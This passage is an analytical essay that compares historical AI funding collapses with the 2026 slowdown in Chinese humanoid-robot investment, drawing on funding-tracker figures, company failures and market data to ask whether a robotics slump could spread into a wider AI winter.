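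General Motors left the robotaxi business when driverless taxis had already begun to work. Companies can lose their money because a technology fails or because a competitor gets it working first. The closures of Argo and Cruise were therefore poor evidence that self-driving cars had no future, since Waymo was just beginning to expand quickly.

### Maps and lidar or end-to-end learning

Tesla's approach is closer to that of today's robot companies. Its cars rely on cameras, without lidar or detailed city maps, and since early 2024 its main driving software has used a neural network, trained on recordings from customers' cars, that turns images into driving commands. In April 2019, before the switch to end-to-end learning, Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee supervising in each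 car, and began removing the supervisors from some cars in January 2026.

By early 2026 Waymo was far ahead in driverless rides, despite collecting data from many fewer cars. This supports Goldberg's advice to start with conventional engineering and let learning take over more of the work later. A detailed map works much like a prior, because it gives the expected positions of lanes and traffic lights before the cameras detect them. Lidar, though not a prior, measures distance directly, so the network does not have to learn to judge it from images alone.

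The comparison isn't entirely fair to Tesla. Waymo drives only in areas it has prepared, while Tesla sells software that works on most American roads if the driver pays attention. Waymo had also been working on driverless cars for years before Tesla began, and it has moved more of its driving to large learned models over time. Most importantly, built-in structure such as maps and lidar may have helped Waymo succeed, but Argo and Cruise used them too and still failed.

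### Why the slump stayed in one branch

The retreat from self-driving cars had little effect on the rest of AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT about five weeks after Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo, and investors who had lost confidence in robotaxis were still willing to fund chatbots. Worldwide investment in AI dipped after 2021, but venture capital was shrinking outside AI too. AI investment was growing again by 2024, the year General Motors gave up on robotaxis.

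How far a funding collapse spread depended partly on who was paying. Ford could close the self-driving company Argo without affecting anyone who worked on language models or advertising. DARPA's decisions in the 1980s affected many more people because the agency funded vision, language, planning and robotics at the same time. The ALPAC committee had been concerned only with machine translation, and the cuts that followed its report were mostly limited to that field.

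Customers could also tell AI products apart, so delays to robotaxis gave them no reason to think worse of translation apps. In 1984, by contrast, Mitch Waldrop of *Science* magazine told the panel on AI's future that the people he met at a public seminar hardly distinguished AI from computers in general. That confusion didn't hurt the computer industry, so it must have mattered less than who controlled the funding.

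### Comparing the causes

| | British AI, 1970s | Expert systems, late 1980s | Self-driving cars, about 2018–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | Search and logic | Hand-written rules | Learned perception with maps and planning rules |
| Built-in knowledge | Little in the general programs | A great deal | A lot |
| Missed promises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who cut the money | One research council | DARPA and many companies | A few large companies |
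| Paying users | Almost none | Some | Very few at first |
| How far the cuts spread | Basic AI research in Britain | Much of American AI | Mostly self-driving cars |

A lack of priors can't be the common cause. Expert systems consisted almost entirely of built-in knowledge, and their funding still collapsed. Argo and Cruise also had plenty of built-in structure. Only the 1970s fit the idea that general methods failed because engineers had put in too little knowledge, and even then the council was also concerned about money and departmental quarrels. People who want robot companies to build in more physics may be right that it would make better robots, but these cases give no reason to think it would protect the companies' funding.

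In all three cases, the method worked in a narrow setting and then failed to transfer. The table-top programs could not handle a larger world, expert systems broke down outside their rules, and self-driving cars struggled with rare events. Today's robot policies have the same weakness, which makes it a more worrying parallel than the lack of priors. But almost every AI system has transferred poorly, including many that made money.

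All three also involved missed deadlines, though these clearly aren't enough to cause a collapse. Waymo took far longer than its early supporters had hoped, and Musk's failed predictions about autonomy did not stop investors from backing Tesla, which had cars to sell in the meantime. Ohlander described a Navy that kept buying computer systems even though work in that field was normally late.

A lack of paying users made the collapses more likely, because a product that supports itself doesn't need funders to keep paying for it. The lack of paying users explains much of the British case and of what happened to Cruise. It explains the collapse of expert systems less well, because they had customers, some of them satisfied. Waymo had hardly any revenue for about a decade but survived because Alphabet could pay for it with advertising income.

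Concentrated funding seems to explain these collapses better than any other factor. In Britain, at DARPA and at General Motors, a small number of people could end a large programme quickly, and the extent of the damage roughly matched the range of work they funded. A funder who supports one branch of AI can cause a sector slump, while one who supports nearly all of it can cause something closer to a winter. Concentrated funding can also help, as it did for Waymo, which had only one main funder for its first decade. When there are few funders, the outcome depends heavily on their decisions.

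Three cases are too few to show which of these causes matters most. If 90% of all ambitious technology programmes missed their deadlines, and lateness had nothing to do with losing funding, three collapses chosen at random would still all include missed deadlines 73% of the time. The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember them for ending badly. Even without that bias, a factor present in only 37% of all funding collapses would appear in all three cases about 5% of the time.

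The cases are also not independent. Expert systems were partly a reaction to the failure of general search, and DARPA was a leading funder in both decades. The agency also helped start the self-driving industry with its robot races in the 2000s. There seems to be no reliable worldwide record of AI funding for the 1970s or 1980s, so nobody can check whether either slump meets the test of a fall by half that lasted three years.

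Even in a small sample, one clear exception refutes the claim that funding collapses only when machines have too little built-in knowledge. Expert systems are that exception, because they had extensive built-in knowledge and still lost funding. They don't refute the weaker claim that robots with too few priors could cause a collapse. That collapse would become an AI winter only if the loss of confidence spread to people who fund other kinds of AI, as it did at DARPA in the 1980s. It did not spread among the investors who turned from robotaxis to chatbots.

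## Whether a robotics slump has begun and could spread

Chinese companies make nearly all of the world's humanoid robots, and investment in China's robotics industry dropped sharply in autumn 2026. In August, investors put 31.3 billion yuan (about $4.7 billion) into 91 deals in embodied AI, the usual Chinese name for AI that controls a robot. In the first half of October, they put 4.9 billion yuan into 19 deals. Huxiu took these figures from IT Juzi, which tracks venture capital.

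### How far funding has fallen

October's total is 84% lower than August's, but it covers only half the month, including the week-long National Day holiday. Investment averaged about 1.0 billion yuan a day in August. If all 19 deals in October came on the eight days outside the holiday, it averaged about 0.6 billion yuan a day over those days, 39% less than in August.

Later figures were worse than this correction suggested. October as a whole had 33 deals worth 10.1 billion yuan, according to 钛媒体's *融资腰斩、IPO收窄*. Only 14 came in the second half of the month, which had no holiday. Excluding the holiday week, October's daily average was 58% below August's.

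November may have been busier. 胡 (2026), in *机器人融资调整，部分VC“收手”了*, counted at least 70 deals from 1 October to 17 November, which would leave 37 for the first 17 days of November. Some of the 37 may be October deals that IT Juzi recorded late. Only two of the 70 raised 1 billion yuan or more.

Trackers disagree about the amounts and sometimes even about the direction. These are three sets of monthly totals for 2026, in billions of yuan:

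| Month | IT Juzi | Gaogong Robotics | Yicai |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 30.9 | about 35 | |
| July | | 31.7 | 8.7 |
| August | 31.3 | 25.7 | 17.5 |
| September | 11.0 | 13.4 | 7.2 |
| October | 10.1 | 17.4 | |

The Gaogong figures come from China Business Journal. The financial news organisation Yicai made a count from IT Juzi's database, but its August total is little more than half of IT Juzi's. The September figure in the first column is from STAR Market Daily, which doesn't name its tracker but gives the same October total as IT Juzi. All three counts show far less funding in September than in August. Funding rose by 30% in October, according to Gaogong. Estimates for the first half of the year range from 43.8 billion yuan to 93.5 billion, presumably because many companies don't disclose exact amounts and trackers fill the gaps differently.

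Even October's total is high by earlier standards. IT Juzi recorded 10.4 billion yuan for all of 2024 and 45.3 billion for 2025, according to 豹变's *具身智能还在等突破，VC已经换赛道了* (2026), so October 2026 was 2.7 times an average month in 2025. In August, 虎嗅网's *半年融资935亿* (2026) forecast a total of more than 150 billion yuan for 2026. If the total is about 150 billion, funding would have to drop below 75 billion a year, or 6.3 billion a month, to have fallen by half. Funding has fallen quickly from an extreme peak, but not yet far enough for a sector slump, which would also have to last for years.

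However, the figures may make the industry look healthier than it is. Companies often announce deals well after agreeing to them, and some deals only transfer existing shares from one investor to another, which brings the company no new money. Xiaofanzhuo, a Chinese publication about start-ups, reports that discounts on existing shares in robotics companies widened from 10% to 35%, and that some sellers asked for only half price.

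### Failures, delays and a flotation

At least 29 Chinese robotics companies have gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since the start of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years* (2026). Infore Robotics, founded in 2020, was valued at $500 million ten months later. Huxiu reports that an automated workshop Infore built for a light-bulb maker had still not passed final inspection two years after the deadline, and a court ordered Infore to repay 26.9 million yuan. Infore's revenue in 2025 was 4.3 million yuan. Smorobot sold almost 100 million yuan of pool-cleaning robots but had trouble collecting the money. Wujing Dynamics announced orders worth nearly 1 billion yuan, but few were firm purchases, and the company stopped work eight months after it started.

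Reports on these failures mention weak sales, late payments and poor cash management, not a lack of training data. Companies also fail in good times. Two American humanoid makers closed while investment in robotics was still growing fast, K-Scale Labs in November 2025 and Cartwheel Robotics in February 2026.

Carmakers have fallen behind on their plans for humanoid robots but haven't abandoned them. Early in 2025, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year. Haike Finance recounts that by January 2026, Musk had admitted that none was doing useful work in Tesla's factories. Tesla has since pushed back the start of production from July or August to sometime before the end of 2026. At the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, the head of robot products resigned after asking where the company would put 10,000 robots once it had built them. But investors had put more than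 $900 million into Xpeng's robot business in August.

Unitree, one of the two largest makers of humanoids, sold shares to the public on 19 August at 150.80 yuan each. Trading opened at 1,100 yuan, which valued the company at 444.9 billion yuan. By 15 October the price had fallen to 404 yuan. It then doubled in 18 trading days, according to 东方财富网's *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元* (2026). On 23 November it stood at 651.89 yuan, according to 卢's *持续拉升，宇树科技涨超10%，市值超2600亿元* (2026). That was 41% below the opening price but more than four times the offer price.

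At that price, Unitree was worth about 950 times its 2025 profit of 278 million yuan. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 56% higher than a year earlier, but profit excluding one-off items fell by 19% as spending on research and development almost tripled. Investors have already paid for many years of rapid growth, so the share price could fall a long way even if Unitree's robots kept improving.

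### Who buys the robots

Companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures quoted by Haike Finance. AgiBot shipped 9,700 and Unitree 7,000, and no other company shipped more than about 1,100. Huxiu (虎嗅网) gives a lower total of about 19,100, over 97% of them from Chinese companies. It also reports that Chinese factories produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the same six months. Unless its production and shipment counts define humanoids differently, about half of the robots produced had not yet shipped.

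Few of the robots do factory work. In the first nine months of 2025, research and education accounted for 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue. Manufacturing, inspection and similar uses brought in 15.7 million yuan, or 2.64%. Public contracts in China showed a similar pattern in the first half of 2026, although they cover the whole industry and aren't directly comparable. Research and educational institutions accounted for 55.5% of these contracts, government bodies and public platforms for 20.6%, and industrial and technology companies for 21.1%.

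Universities buy humanoids to experiment on and can stop buying once their laboratories have enough. Suppose they want 10,000 robots in total, buy 5,000 a year for two years, and replace each robot after five years. After the first two years, they need only about 2,000 replacements a year, so sales fall by 60% even though no customer is dissatisfied. New laboratories or much better models would soften the drop, but a company that had built factories to supply 5,000 a year would still be in trouble.

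Some public purchases are even less secure. 钛媒体 describes an arrangement in which a local government and a robot maker jointly set up a data-collection centre. The centre buys the maker's robots, uses them to record training data, and sells the data back to the maker. Each sale counts as revenue, but much of the money came from the government or the maker itself. If the government stops paying, both the robot sales and the data supply stop. 钛媒体 cites a Reuters report that some robot makers could lose 60% to 70% of their valuation if investors excluded revenue connected with such centres.

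Factory orders would be more dependable because a robot that saves money gives its owner a reason to buy another. But a quality manager at a Chinese manufacturer told 钛媒体 that owners would want robots to cost less than workers, who earn 70,000 to 80,000 yuan a year. The manager said owners would also worry about who pays if a broken robot delays an order. Unitree's humanoids cost about 168,000 yuan on average in 2025. At that price, a robot that fully replaced such a worker would pay for itself in just over two years, before maintenance and electricity. 虎嗅网 puts the actual payback time in industry at five to eight years, so robots evidently do much less than a worker's full job, cost a lot to install, or both.

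UBTech has concentrated on factories, with customers such as BYD and Foxconn. It delivered 1,079 humanoids in 2025, up from three the year before, and lost 790 million yuan.

### Money that is still arriving

American investors have shown less doubt. In October, Physical Intelligence was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, nearly double its valuation earlier in the year, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). The company had just opened its latest models to outside developers, which increased investors' interest. Skild AI, which investors valued at $14 billion in January, said in September that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million. Worldwide, robotics and physical AI companies raised $33.4 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $28.7 billion raised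 in all of 2025, according to PitchBook figures quoted by 钛媒体.

Chinese investors haven't stopped either, but they have become choosier. Gasgoo's *From "Missing Out" to "Landmines"* (2026) found that 49 Chinese robotics and component companies announced new funding or investment in October, 19 of them focused on a specific use such as elderly care. Only four disclosed amounts of around 1 billion yuan, compared with ten such deals in June. On 23 and 24 November, three companies announced rounds of 100 million yuan or more, and none makes general-purpose humanoids. 凤凰网科技's *48小时3笔亿元融资，具身智能不交“人形税”了？* (2026) describes their products as a combined robot hand and control model, dexterous hands for other robot makers, and a tennis practice machine.

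The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla expects more than half of robotics start-ups to be worth less in 2030 than they are now, according to Le Fil IA's *Les valorisations de la plupart des start-up de robotique vont baisser* (2026), an automated summary of an article in The Information. He also expects robotics to have its equivalent of ChatGPT within two years and the surviving start-ups to do extremely well.

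Khosla's forecast could come true even if the industry grows. If ten start-ups are worth $1 billion each, and six lose 80% of their value while the other four become five times as valuable, their total value rises from $10 billion to $21.2 billion. Most investors could still lose money, depending on which companies they chose.

### Why Chinese investors pulled back

Many investors blame the cooling on the difficulty of selling their shares. A venture fund profits when it sells its stake, which in China nearly always happens after the company goes public. One investor told 豹变 that weak share prices were the most direct reason for the cooling. In early September, news organisations reported that Chinese regulators had informally slowed humanoid makers' listings, partly because they doubted that revenue from state-backed projects reflected real demand. More than 50 robotics companies were waiting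 to list in Hong Kong. A fund that can't expect to sell for years may stop investing even if it believes the robots will eventually work.

The timing supports this explanation. By IT Juzi's count, funding peaked the month Unitree went public and fell by 65% in September, when reports of the tighter rules appeared. But companies announce deals late, so some investors had probably pulled back earlier. Another investor told 豹变 that colleagues had largely stopped looking at robotics at the start of 2026, long before either event.

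Disappointment with learned control has also played some part. Xie Siyuan of the investment firm Yijing Capital told China Business Journal that expectations of vision-language-action models have fallen because the models lack the data to keep improving. Xie is now looking for systems that can generalise from very little data. This is the reason the forecast would predict, but it comes from a single investor. Others worry instead that general-purpose models have become so much better at controlling robots that start-ups with specialised models may lose their advantage. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks for two-armed robots, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November, compared with 27.6% for the previous version.

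Too many companies were also working on humanoids. China's economic planning agency warned in 2025 that there were more than 150. Several start-ups doubled their valuations from 10 billion to 20 billion yuan within four months. Hardly any business could grow that fast, so valuations would probably have fallen even if robots had improved as their makers planned.

Investors' difficulty selling their shares and ordinary repricing seem to explain most of the fall. The limits of learned control may have contributed indirectly. Factories hesitate to buy robots partly because the robots cope badly with unfamiliar situations, and regulators would have had less reason to question robot makers' revenue if more factories were buying. If regulators relax the rules, investors' response would help separate these causes. If money returns quickly, they were mainly worried about selling their shares, but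 if it stays away, they have probably lost confidence in the robots.

### How a slump could spread

Trouble would probably spread first within robotics. AgiBot, Unitree and other robot makers have been investing in their suppliers and in younger start-ups. Gasgoo warns that if the robot makers' own production falls short, these shareholdings could spread the damage to the companies they invested in. A supplier might then lose a customer and an investor at the same time.

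A robotics slump could spread to the rest of AI most directly through shared investors. HongShan, a large Chinese venture firm, took part in at least 20 robotics funding rounds in the first half of 2026 and eight in the third quarter, according to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Financing Momentum Cools in Second Half* (2026). If funds like this lose heavily on robots, they will have less money for other AI companies and more trouble raising new funds. Their own backers may also become less willing to trust promises about AI.

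So far, the money that left Chinese robotics seems to have gone to other technologies. STAR Market Daily reports that investors have been returning to semiconductors. Chip companies raised 109.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, 91% more than a year earlier, and at least ten AI chip makers completed rounds in October. Much of this money is a bet on demand for AI computing. Other investors turned to quantum computing, nuclear fusion and commercial spaceflight. This shift is the best available test of whether a robotics slump spreads, and in its first months AI chips gained investment while robotics lost it. But it is still early, and STAR Market Daily also found companies building up cash in case funding becomes scarce more widely, including in quantum computing.

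Governments could spread a slump more widely than private funds could. In the first quarter of 2026, state investment platforms, industrial companies and local government funds were the main investors in Chinese robotics. If the Chinese government reduced its support for AI in general, it could hurt many branches of the field at once, as DARPA's cuts did in the 1980s. But in August, China's planning agency warned local governments about robotics in particular, telling them not to rush into it blindly.

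Robot makers also buy chips, so a fall in their orders would hurt chip companies, but the effect would be small. Unitree spent 263 million yuan, or about $39 million, on all its research and development in nine months. Even if robotics companies worldwide had spent all of the $33.4 billion they raised in the first half of 2026 on chips, the total would be less than 4% of what Anthropic alone has committed to future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure.

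Public confidence is harder to measure. A widely publicised accident or the collapse of a famous humanoid maker could make people more sceptical of AI companies' promises generally. In the recent boom, however, confidence has mostly spread from AI to robots. An investor told 豹变 that ChatGPT's success made it much easier to believe in robots, because both had something to do with AI. This suggests that robotics depends more on confidence in AI than the reverse.

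### What protects the rest of AI

Robotics is too small for its own losses to cause a winter. PitchBook's $28.7 billion for robotics in 2025 is about 5% of the $581.7 billion that companies worldwide invested in AI that year, by Stanford's count. That share is rough because the two sources define their categories differently, but it is far below the half of AI investment that would have to disappear for a winter. For a robotics slump to become a winter, investors would have to withdraw about nine dollars from other AI for every dollar they withdrew from robots.

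They would also have to ignore other companies' sales. In November 2026 Fortune reported, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that the company's quarterly revenue was $17 billion, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. Almost none of that can depend on robots, since robotics companies are too small to be major customers, and customers who use Claude to write software have no reason to cancel because humanoid robots can't do housework. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, about 3% of revenue, so customers were paying for nearly all of its running costs. Its revenue is similar to the advertising revenue that Pieter Abbeel pointed to in 2016, but much larger.

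But revenue protects a company only if it grows as fast as the company's obligations. According to the same Fortune report, Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

### A downturn that starts without robots

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% to about 47% in the third quarter. If revenue grew by 47% a quarter for another year, it would reach about $79 billion a quarter, and the commitments would equal less than three years of revenue at that rate. If growth stopped instead, the commitments would equal 13 years of revenue, and the company might have to renegotiate its contracts. Data-centre builders would then lose business they had borrowed money to serve, chipmakers would lose orders, and lenders would become reluctant to finance anything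 connected with AI. If several large AI companies had this problem at once, investment across the field could fall by half even if robotics played no part.

Higher interest rates could start the same process, as could cheaper rival models that force companies to cut their prices, or customers who decide that AI saves them less than they had hoped. Investors have already turned against some AI companies without any prompting from robotics. On 3 November, Yicai reported that shares in "Yi Zhong Tian", the nickname for a group of Chinese suppliers of optical parts for data centres, had fallen more than 60% from their peak. A fund manager blamed high valuations and worries about interest rates and slower profit growth. Unitree's shares were recovering at the time.

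A general downturn would probably hit robotics harder than most of AI, because so many robotics companies depend on investors to pay their running costs. Funding for robotics and for the rest of AI would then fall together, and people could easily mistake the robotics slump for the cause. The order of events would help show whether it was. If investors left chatbots and coding tools only after robot makers failed, and while AI companies' sales were still growing well, the robotics slump could plausibly have spread. If AI companies' sales faltered first, the winter would have come as forecast, but from a different cause.
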